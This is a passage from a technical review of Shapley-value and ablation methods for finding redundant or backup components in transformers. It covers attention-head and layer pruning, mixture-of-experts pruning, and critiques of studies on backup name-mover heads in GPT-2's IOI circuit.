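Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the same idea to attention heads. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual transformer with 144 heads, on English examples only. They hypothesized that some heads serve particular languages and interfere with others. For each language, *v* was accuracy on 512 examples, and removing a head meant setting its output to zero. They removed every head whose score was negative with high confidence and left the remaining weights unchanged.

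For one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Held and Yang removed four to nine heads per language. Accuracy on separate test examples rose in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, and removing the heads ranked lowest by gradient raised it by about 0.4. One head, in the sixth layer, had a negative score in every language except Swahili.

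The other task, labelling parts of speech, gave more uneven results. In seven of the 13 languages, no head had a clearly negative score, so nothing changed. Chinese accuracy improved most, from 50.2% to 62.6%, after 18 heads were removed. But removing 18 heads at random also raised it, to 55.3%, so over 40% of that gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads. The other five languages improved by 1.6 points on average.

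The gradient score is a weak alternative to Shapley values for finding harmful heads because it measures how strongly a head affects the error but not in which direction. Single ablation can distinguish harmful heads from useful ones, and it needs only 144 runs per language. It is the natural alternative for repair, where the aim is to improve a nearly intact network, but Held and Yang did not test it. Their Shapley scores took several days on a single GPU and about 100 times as much computation as the gradient scores.

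Held and Yang's scores also give redundant heads less credit than true Shapley values do. To save computation, they stopped each ordering once fewer than half of the heads were left, which skips most of the cases where a copy gets credit. Each of two identical heads scores a quarter of what it would score without a copy, instead of half. Each of four identical heads scores 1/32 of that amount, instead of a quarter.

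This shortcut did not hurt pruning. When Held and Yang gradually removed heads in order of score, scores computed with early stopping and selective sampling kept accuracy 1.6 points higher on average than ordinary sampled Shapley values did. With 44% of the heads left, the gap was 15.1 points. Sampling noise may explain some of that gap. Another likely reason is that ordinary Shapley values average over networks with nearly all heads missing, which are of little relevance to someone who plans to remove a third of them.

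### Why a ranking can choose the wrong set

The lowest-scoring components are not always the best set to remove, although pruning by score assumes they are. In the three-head network from earlier, A, B and C all have a Shapley value of 1, so their scores don't favor removing one pair over another. But removing A and B lowers the output by 2 logits, while removing A and C lowers it by 1. The difference comes from the interaction between A and B, which can't be determined from individual scores.

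Larger groups make this worse. Suppose 20 copies share a 2-logit signal, so each scores 0.1, and one unrelated head adds 0.5. If we need to remove 20 of the 21 heads, removing those with the lowest scores eliminates all the copies and loses 2 logits. Removing 19 copies and the unrelated head would lose only 0.5. Perfect copies always have equal scores, so any cutoff based on scores alone either keeps all of them or removes all of them. Recalculating the scores after each removal solves the problem here, because each remaining copy's score rises as the number of copies falls. With three copies left, each scores 0.67 and ranks above the unrelated head.

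Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, discuss this problem for the channels of image classifiers. They judge a ranking by comparing it with an "oracle" ranking built from the measured performance of whole sets of channels. To reduce computation, one of their approximations averages only over coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty. The nearly empty ones help with redundancy, because a channel has its full effect when its copies are absent. This works best when all the players belong to one layer, as they do here, because the rest of the network is still running.

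Studies of whole layers in language models show the same problem on a small scale. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed one or two layers and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Layers removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.98 |
| 10 | 14.99 |
| 11 | 15.02 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.45 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.43 |

Removing layer 27 or layer 10 alone does the least damage, but the best pair to remove is 10 and 11. Removing layer 27 first and then retesting the others also leads to the wrong pair. The difference is only 0.03, so the example shows that both methods can choose the wrong pair, but not that the error matters much when removing two layers.

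Ding and colleagues' solution is to estimate a Shapley value for each layer and remove the lowest-scoring layers. They run the model with random sets of layers missing, train a small network to predict the results, and use its predictions to calculate the scores. The value function is the original model's perplexity divided by the pruned model's. Each layer still gets a single score, so this method can't guarantee the best set of layers to remove either. The table compares it with SLEB, which removes layers one after another, when each method removes 12 layers. Lower perplexity is better.

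| Model | Test text | SLEB | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | WikiText2 | 58 | 38 |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 44 | 29 |
| Vicuna-7B | WikiText2 | 66 | 68 |
| Vicuna-7B | C4 | 47 | 43 |
| Llama-3-8B | WikiText2 | 127 | 305 |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 90 | 66 |

Ding and colleagues overstate these results when they describe their method as consistently superior. Their pruned Llama-3-8B does much better than SLEB's on one collection of text and much worse on another, so which method looks better can depend on the test text.

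Earlier work on layers used stronger approximations. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates layer Shapley values without removing more than four layers at once, so it could not detect a group of five or more layers that can replace one another. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 1 divided by perplexity as *v*, which is the same as Ding and colleagues' value function apart from a constant factor. It gives 32 × 2³² as the number of evaluations needed to score 32 layers exactly. Only 2³² are needed, because each one can be used to score every layer, but that is still over four billion.

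### Choosing attention heads with their interactions

Butler and colleagues used their 5,000 runs on 96 heads of Llama-3.1-8B to test whether knowing the interactions helps in choosing which heads to keep. The heads came from three neighbouring layers, and the researchers repeated the experiment for early, middle and late layers. The value function was accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They fitted two formulas to the results: ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, and LASSO, a linear fit without them. They used each formula to search for the best set of heads to keep at three sizes, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions.

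ProxySPEX's choices scored higher than LASSO's at every size and in all three groups of layers. They also beat the best of 5,000 randomly chosen sets of the same size. The comparison with LASSO is better evidence for interactions than the pruning results above, because both formulas were fitted to the same runs and differed mainly in whether they could represent interactions. However, the accuracies appear only in a chart, and each of the 111 questions is worth 0.9 percentage points, so a small gap could be due to chance.

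Butler and colleagues measured how much of the variation in accuracy came from single heads, from interactions within a layer and from interactions across layers. The within-layer share grew markedly in later layers. The measure squares Fourier coefficients, which removes their sign, so it doesn't distinguish redundancy from synergy.

Part of the interaction within layers may also come from the method of ablation. After setting the ablated heads to zero, Butler and colleagues multiplied the output of the remaining heads in that layer by the total number of heads divided by the number left. This keeps the layer's output at roughly its usual size, but it makes heads interact even if their contributions only add up. Take a layer with two unrelated heads that each add 1 logit:

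| Intact heads | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Either one | 1 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With rescaling, the two heads look exactly like the redundant pair A and B. In a layer of 32 heads, the effect on any one pair is weaker, but it applies to every pair within the layer and not to pairs that span layers. Butler and colleagues rescaled all three groups of layers in the same way, so rescaling can't fully explain the growth with depth unless the later layers are more sensitive to it. Repeating the runs without rescaling would show how much of the interaction remains.

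### Scores without ablations

Several recent methods are described in terms of cooperative games but calculate their scores without ablating anything. This is faster, since one pass over sample text replaces thousands of runs. Many of these methods are for models like Mixtral, where a *router* selects a few experts for each token but all the experts have to stay in memory.

Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, score pairs of experts as well as single experts. A pair's score is the product of the sizes of the two experts' outputs, averaged over the tokens that use both. To choose which experts to remove, their method, HOPE, searches for the set with the smallest total of single and pair scores. Without the pair scores, it makes the same choices as REAP, a leading earlier method. They compared five methods on three models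 with up to 122 billion parameters. HOPE had the best average rank, and its lead was largest when they removed 40–50% of the experts. At those rates it beat REAP in every test on a benchmark of software engineering tasks, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

Information about pairs helps in choosing sets, but HOPE's pair terms don't measure whether one expert can replace another. They come from squaring the error. If two experts each add 1 to the same number, removing one causes a squared error of 1 and removing both causes 4, although their contributions simply add up. And if the router uses one expert only when the other is unavailable, the two never work on the same token, so their pair term is zero even though they are perfect backups.

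*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) calculates "Shapley-style" scores from the router's choices. The value of a group of experts is the number of times the router selected exactly that group. To estimate the group's value without one of its members, Zhang counts how many of the observed groups contain all the other members. An expert could score well even if its output were always zero, provided the router kept selecting it. Zhang says the method does not aim to recover the exact Shapley value.

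When Zhang's method removed 40% of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell only from 82.9% to 81.3%. Accuracy fell to 79.1% with the best competing method and to 57.3% when the least-used experts were removed. Zhang prunes the model separately for each benchmark, so the 81.3% is an average over seven specialised models, not the accuracy of one general model.

The study of attention heads that uses entropy as its value function goes furthest from measuring effects. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, gives each head this score:

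score of head *i* = entropy of *i* + ½ × the sum of its mutual information with every other head in the layer

Mutual information measures how much two heads' attention patterns have in common. A head whose output has no effect on the rest of the network can still get a high score, because its attention can still vary enough to have high entropy. If *v* is measured by ablating heads instead, such a head is a null player and its Shapley value is zero. The Shapley formula only divides up whatever *v* measures, so scores based on how attention varies don't measure a head's effect on the network.

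The plus sign in Bouchaffra's formula also affects which heads are pruned first. The general formula for dividends gives *minus* the mutual information for a pair. Suppose two heads behave identically, a third is unrelated to them, and each has an entropy of 6. Bouchaffra's formula scores the identical heads 6 + 3 = 9 each and the unrelated head 6, so pruning would start with the unrelated head. With the correct sign, the identical heads score 6 − 3 = 3 each, so pruning would start with one of them.

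The mutual information figures are doubtful too. In the first layer of BERT, an early language model, nearly every pair of heads scores about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as high redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The formula gives exactly this value for any two heads whose recorded patterns never repeat across examples, even if the heads have nothing in common. The result probably reflects the sample size rather than the heads' behaviour.

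Bouchaffra tested the scores by ablation afterwards. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity on maths problems from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. At 12% or less, random removal sometimes did better. The result at 20% shows that the scores have some connection with importance, but entropy alone might do as well without the pair terms. A ranking by single ablation would be a stronger baseline than random removal.

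## Checking the scores against known backup heads

Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads in the IOI circuit as backup name movers, so researchers can check whether a score identifies them. Three studies from 2026 tried different scores on this circuit. Aghilar and colleagues calculated unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues compared noising with denoising. Gong and colleagues measured how much a head's effect grows after the name movers are removed. None of the three studies reports Shapley values for the heads.

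| | Aghilar and colleagues | Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads scored | Ten, then 26 | All 144 | The 141 that are not name movers |
| Replacement value | Mean output on 30 sentences with unrelated names | Output on a matching prompt with unrelated names | Zero, with three others as a check |
| Measure | Logit difference | Logit difference | Size of the change across all output logits |
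| Prompts | 30, with five random seeds | 1,000 pairs | 96, with four random seeds |

The *ROC-AUC* is a common summary of such a check. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The labels are imperfect because Wang and colleagues kept the heads whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold, a choice they called arbitrary. A high-ranking head without the label may therefore still be a real backup.

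### Every coalition of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 coalitions of three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate-token and previous-token groups. The eight backup heads stayed intact in every run, so the experiment could not measure whether they can replace the name movers. Aghilar and colleagues' main finding is about three other heads, which they describe as nearly invisible when heads are tested one at a time.

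| Head | Role | Logits added when restored alone | Most logits added to any coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | 0.44 |

However, the single-head test here restores one head while the other nine stay ablated, since the paper's appendix says that a coalition lists the heads left intact. Aghilar and colleagues equate this with ordinary activation patching, but ordinary noising changes one head and leaves all the others working. Noising finds these heads easily. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' noising results, head 4.11 ranks 7th out of 144, 10.0 ranks 10th and 9.9 ranks 12th. The two name movers probably add nothing when restored alone because the S-inhibition heads that steer their attention are ablated. If so, their high synergy shows that they depend on earlier heads and isn't evidence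 about backups.

The definition of a coalition also determines how to read the interactions, since redundancy among intact heads looks like synergy among ablated ones. In Aghilar and colleagues' table, pairs of name movers have a mean synergy of 0.272 and a mean redundancy of 0.165, and pairs of S-inhibition heads have 0.200 and 0.039, although the paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mostly redundant. A pair can have both synergy and redundancy because each score is the pair's most extreme value over 256 contexts.

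Other pairs fit the known circuit better. The duplicate-token head and the induction head have a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, as expected for two routes for the same signal. The S-inhibition heads use that signal, and their pairings with the induction head have a mean synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy.

In the 26-head experiment, pairs of name movers lean slightly towards redundancy, at 0.236 against 0.203. But this set differs slightly from the IOI circuit, as it includes only five of the eight documented backups, and Aghilar and colleagues count one of those, 10.10, as a name mover. Their summary of role pairs has no row for backups, so it doesn't show how the backups interact with the name movers.

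As a rough check, we can leave out the three name movers and rank the other 23 heads by redundant part. This ranking identifies the five documented backups with a ROC-AUC of about 0.19, far worse than chance. This is the weakness described earlier for late heads, since each of these backups lowers the logit difference when restored alone. The two negative name movers have the highest redundant parts, 3.07 and 2.70. Restoring either one alone helps, but restoring it in other contexts does harm. The method counts the whole difference between these effects as redundancy, even if no other head can do the same job.

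### Backups that noising ranks low

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that noising ranks the four backups that behave most like name movers (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0) much lower than denoising does. Denoising ranks them between 4th and 12th, and noising between 15th and 128th. One would expect this if the name movers normally make these heads unnecessary. To test this, the researchers ablated all three name movers and measured the noising effects again.

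| Backup | Denoising rank | Noising rank | Noising effect, name movers intact | Change once they are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 4 | 20 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | 5 | 15 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.1 | 6 | 21 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.7 | 9 | 11 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 10.2 | 11 | 29 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 9.0 | 12 | 128 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 11.9 | 16 | 33 | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 11.2 | 142 | 141 | −0.359 | +0.596 |

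Three of the four name-mover-like heads barely respond to the loss of the name movers. The largest changes are in heads 10.2 and 11.2, which behave less like name movers, and 11.2 switches from harming the task to helping it. A gap between noising and denoising therefore shows that a head interacts with something in the network, but not that it backs up a particular group of heads. Heads that aren't backups can also show this gap, as name mover 9.6 does when it falls from 2nd to 142nd in rank.

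The sign of an interaction can also be misleading. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, has a noising effect of −1.25 in the intact model and +0.27 once the name movers are ablated. This change of about 1.5 logits is more than twice as large as any backup's. A search for the heads whose effect on the logit difference rises most would therefore rank 10.7 above every documented backup, even though most of its rise comes from no longer lowering the logit difference.

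All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover also have the sign of redundancy. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm from negative name mover 10.7, probably because the model then predicts "Mary" less strongly and 10.7 has less to suppress. Neither head performs the other's function. Aghilar and colleagues found the same sign for such pairs in their 26-head experiment, where redundancy exceeded synergy by an average of 0.877, and classified it as redundancy.

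### Removing the name movers first

Gong and colleagues' method, *conditional co-ablation*, looks for heads that matter more after a chosen group is gone. The researcher supplies this group, called the *primary set*, which for the IOI task is the three name movers. The method then works as follows:

1. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the model's output logits change.
2. Ablate the primary set and record the logits again.
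3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn and record the further change.
4. Subtract the size of the change in step 1 from the size of the change in step 3.

To measure size, let δₜ be the change in token *t*'s logit, *p*ₜ the token's probability in the intact model, and *m* the average change weighted by those probabilities. Then

size = Σ *p*ₜ(δₜ − *m*)², averaged over prompts

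Subtracting *m* removes any change shared by all the logits, since such a change would not affect the model's predictions. The formula covers every token, so the method does not require the right answer.

The three-head network shows why step 4 matters. If A is the primary set and we measure effect size as the squared change in output, ablating B has an effect of 0 while A is intact and 2² = 4 after A is ablated, so B scores 4. Ablating C has an effect of 1 in both cases, so C scores 0. Without the subtraction, C would also get a positive score, even though its effect doesn't depend on A.

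The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all damage dividends that link it to the removed heads. For a primary set *P* and a candidate head *u*, the damage from ablating *P* and *u* together is the sum of the dividends of all their subsets. Subtracting the damage from ablating *P* alone cancels every subset without *u*. Subtracting the damage from ablating *u* alone then leaves only the sets that contain *u* and at least one member of *P*. If *P* consists of three name movers, these sets are three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Measuring the change in the head's effect gives the sum of these seven dividends without calculating each one separately.

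The sum is not the final score, however, because step 4 compares sizes. If δ is the head's effect in the intact model and Δ is the change in that effect, then for a single number

score = (δ + Δ)² − δ² = Δ² + 2δΔ

A completely dormant backup has δ = 0, so its score is Δ². For head 10.7, the noising effects above give δ = −1.25 and Δ = 1.52, so the score is about −1.5 even though the interaction is large. Negative scores are useful for finding backups because they exclude heads that mostly stop doing harm, but those heads also contribute to self-repair. The score may also exclude a real backup such as 11.2, whose effect shrinks in magnitude as it changes from −0.36 to +0.24.

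### How well the ranking matches the labels

Conditional co-ablation achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. Pairing each of the eight backups with each of the other 133 heads gives 1,064 pairs. Conditional co-ablation ranked the backup higher in about 1,001 of them, and single ablation in about 642. Conditional co-ablation was less accurate at the top of its ranking, where four of the top eight heads and about six of the top 20 were documented backups. Single ablation had none in its top 20.

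All eight backups are in the last three layers, so even a score that only ranked the heads in those layers above all the others would get about 0.91. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within those layers.

| Score | All 141 heads | Last three layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| AtP* (gradient-based) | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| How closely a head's output size tracks the name movers' | 0.93 | 0.776 |
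| Attention to "Mary" | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Change in direct contribution after ablating the name movers | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.909 |

Two scores that need no ablation do very well in the first column but much worse in the second. Conditional co-ablation holds up best, so its success doesn't come from favouring late heads.

Much of the result comes from the subtraction. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect after the name movers are removed gives 0.758 over all 141 heads. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them gives 0.984 and places all eight backups in the top 20, though the difference from the standard score isn't statistically significant.

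This check may also be circular, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues made a second list without that ablation. It contains five heads that attend to "Mary" and tend to copy names but contribute little directly in the intact model. Three of them are documented backups. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and single ablation scored 0.444.

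The match depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the output change, and their depth in the network. With these as the primary sets, the ROC-AUC was about 0.40. Comparable damage alone therefore doesn't make the backups stand out.

The replacement value mattered less. Conditional co-ablation scored between 0.961 and 0.974 when outputs were replaced with means, resampled outputs or random noise with a matching mean and spread. Single ablation varied more, from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means, but stayed well below conditional co-ablation.

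### Testing the selected heads

Gong and colleagues also checked whether the selected heads compensate for the name movers. They ablated the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads. Freezing them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads' response therefore helps maintain the right answer.

This test can't identify backups by itself, though. Freezing the top eight heads from AtP* caused a drop of 1.36 logits, but none of them is a documented backup. Heads can respond in many ways that support the output, including by harming it less.

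A stricter test compares ablating the name movers and the selected heads with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, against 1.24 for random heads. This is a modest improvement in a model whose intact logit difference is 2.57, though Gong and colleagues call the two results a close match. The match was better for the full distribution of predicted tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads.

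The conditional score is much better at picking out the documented backups than at predicting how much repair each head provides. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of primary set (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three prompt formats. They then froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much repair each provided. The rank correlation between this repair and the conditional score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. Even for the name movers, it averaged 0.204.

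Gong and colleagues also tested induction in eight other models. In each, they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten more chosen by a score, then divided the resulting damage by the damage when the ten were chosen at random. Conditional co-ablation beat random selection in all eight models. Averaged over six model families, its ratio was 6.70, against 4.20 for single ablation. That lead comes from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, without which the averages are 3.55 for conditional co-ablation and 4.41 for single ablation. A method can score well in this experiment by choosing any heads whose removal does a lot of damage, including heads that already matter in the intact model, so the results are weak evidence of how well either method finds backups.

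### Gradient scores that allow for self-repair

Gradients take less computation than ablations because one backward pass can score every head. But self-repair can also hide a component's importance in gradient scores. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair within a single attention head. The head computes an attention score for each earlier position, and a step called *softmax* converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, so reducing the weight on one position increases the weight on others.

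Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions that hold the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores shifts all the weight to the other position, and the output remains 1. Removing both leaves only the third position, and the output falls to 0. The first two positions are redundant in the same way as heads A and B.

The gradient has the same blind spot. If *s*ⱼ is the weight on position *j* and *g*ⱼ is how strongly the final output responds to that weight, the gradient for the position's attention score is

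*s*ⱼ × (*g*ⱼ − the weighted average of all the *g*'s)

In the example, if the final output equals the head's output, *g* is 1 for the first two positions and the weighted average is also 1, so both gradients are 0.

GIM (gradient interaction modifications) changes the gradient calculation in three ways and leaves the model's predictions alone:

- It recalculates softmax with the weights spread more evenly, which brings in positions with different values, so the terms no longer cancel so completely.
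- It holds the LayerNorm scale fixed, which removes the repair that comes from rescaling.
- It divides the gradient by two wherever the network multiplies two signals, so that they share the credit.

Edin and colleagues report that GIM identifies important components more faithfully than earlier gradient methods on models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured faithfulness by how much the output changed when they removed the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked components. They did not test GIM on the IOI circuit, and neither did Gong and colleagues, so it is unclear whether GIM can find the known backup heads.

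GIM may not be able to find all the backup heads from the intact model. Its corrections address softmax and LayerNorm, but a backup may be dormant because another head is present. Results from Gong and colleagues suggest that gradients work much better when compared before and after removing the primary set. The researchers tested *attribution patching* (AtP), which multiplies a head's output by its gradient, and AtP*, a refinement that reduces cancellation by leaving out one layer's contribution at a time.

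| Method | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Full ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The difference in AtP* does almost as well as conditional co-ablation with far fewer passes through the network. AtP* takes 12 forward and 12 backward passes in each state, while conditional co-ablation takes 283 forward passes. Unlike conditional co-ablation, the difference in AtP* requires knowing the right and wrong answers.

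Correcting for LayerNorm can help ablation methods too. When Gong and colleagues held the LayerNorm scale at its values from the intact model, the ROC-AUC for conditional co-ablation rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

### Which head is the backup?

Even when Shapley values detect redundancy, they can't identify which component writes the output in the intact model and which is the backup. In the earlier self-repairing pair, A writes 3 and B writes whatever is missing, and each has a Shapley value of 1.5. If B wrote 3 and A filled the gap, every output would be the same, and so would the Shapley values.

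The IOI circuit comes close to this case. If we treat the name movers as one player and the eight backups as another, we can calculate their Shapley values from the losses that Gong and colleagues measured.

| | Name movers | Backups |
|---|---|---|
| Added when restored first | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Added when restored second | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Direct contribution in the intact model | 2.52 | 0.57 |

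The backups get slightly more credit than the name movers they replace, although the name movers contribute over four times as much directly in the intact model. That direct contribution distinguishes the two groups, but *v* doesn't include it.

Conditional co-ablation doesn't solve this problem by itself either. In the pair A and B, B gets the same backup score when A is removed as A gets when B is removed. The method can label B as the backup only because the researcher has already chosen A as the primary.

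One objection is that this choice assumes much of what the researcher wants to find out, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the primary set is a separate problem. The researcher may not need to know the whole set, since removing just one name mover still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. However, adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. With an entirely wrong set, the method still produces a ranking, but it is worse than chance, and the researcher can't tell this from the ranking alone.

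Denoising could identify the primary heads in this circuit. In Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues' results, the three name movers have the three highest denoising effects of all 144 heads. This may not work in other circuits, since a backup that can do the job alone may also have a large denoising effect. It would be sensible to check each head's direct contribution in the intact model before deciding which heads are primary.

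The main advantage of Shapley values and interaction indices here is that they don't require a primary set. They could reveal an unsuspected redundant group, and direct contributions could then show which of its members are active. Testing this on the IOI circuit would take little compute. Gong and colleagues ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per ablation. At that speed, testing all 2,048 coalitions of the name movers and backups would take about 41 seconds, and sampling 1,000 orderings of all 144 heads would take about 50 minutes.
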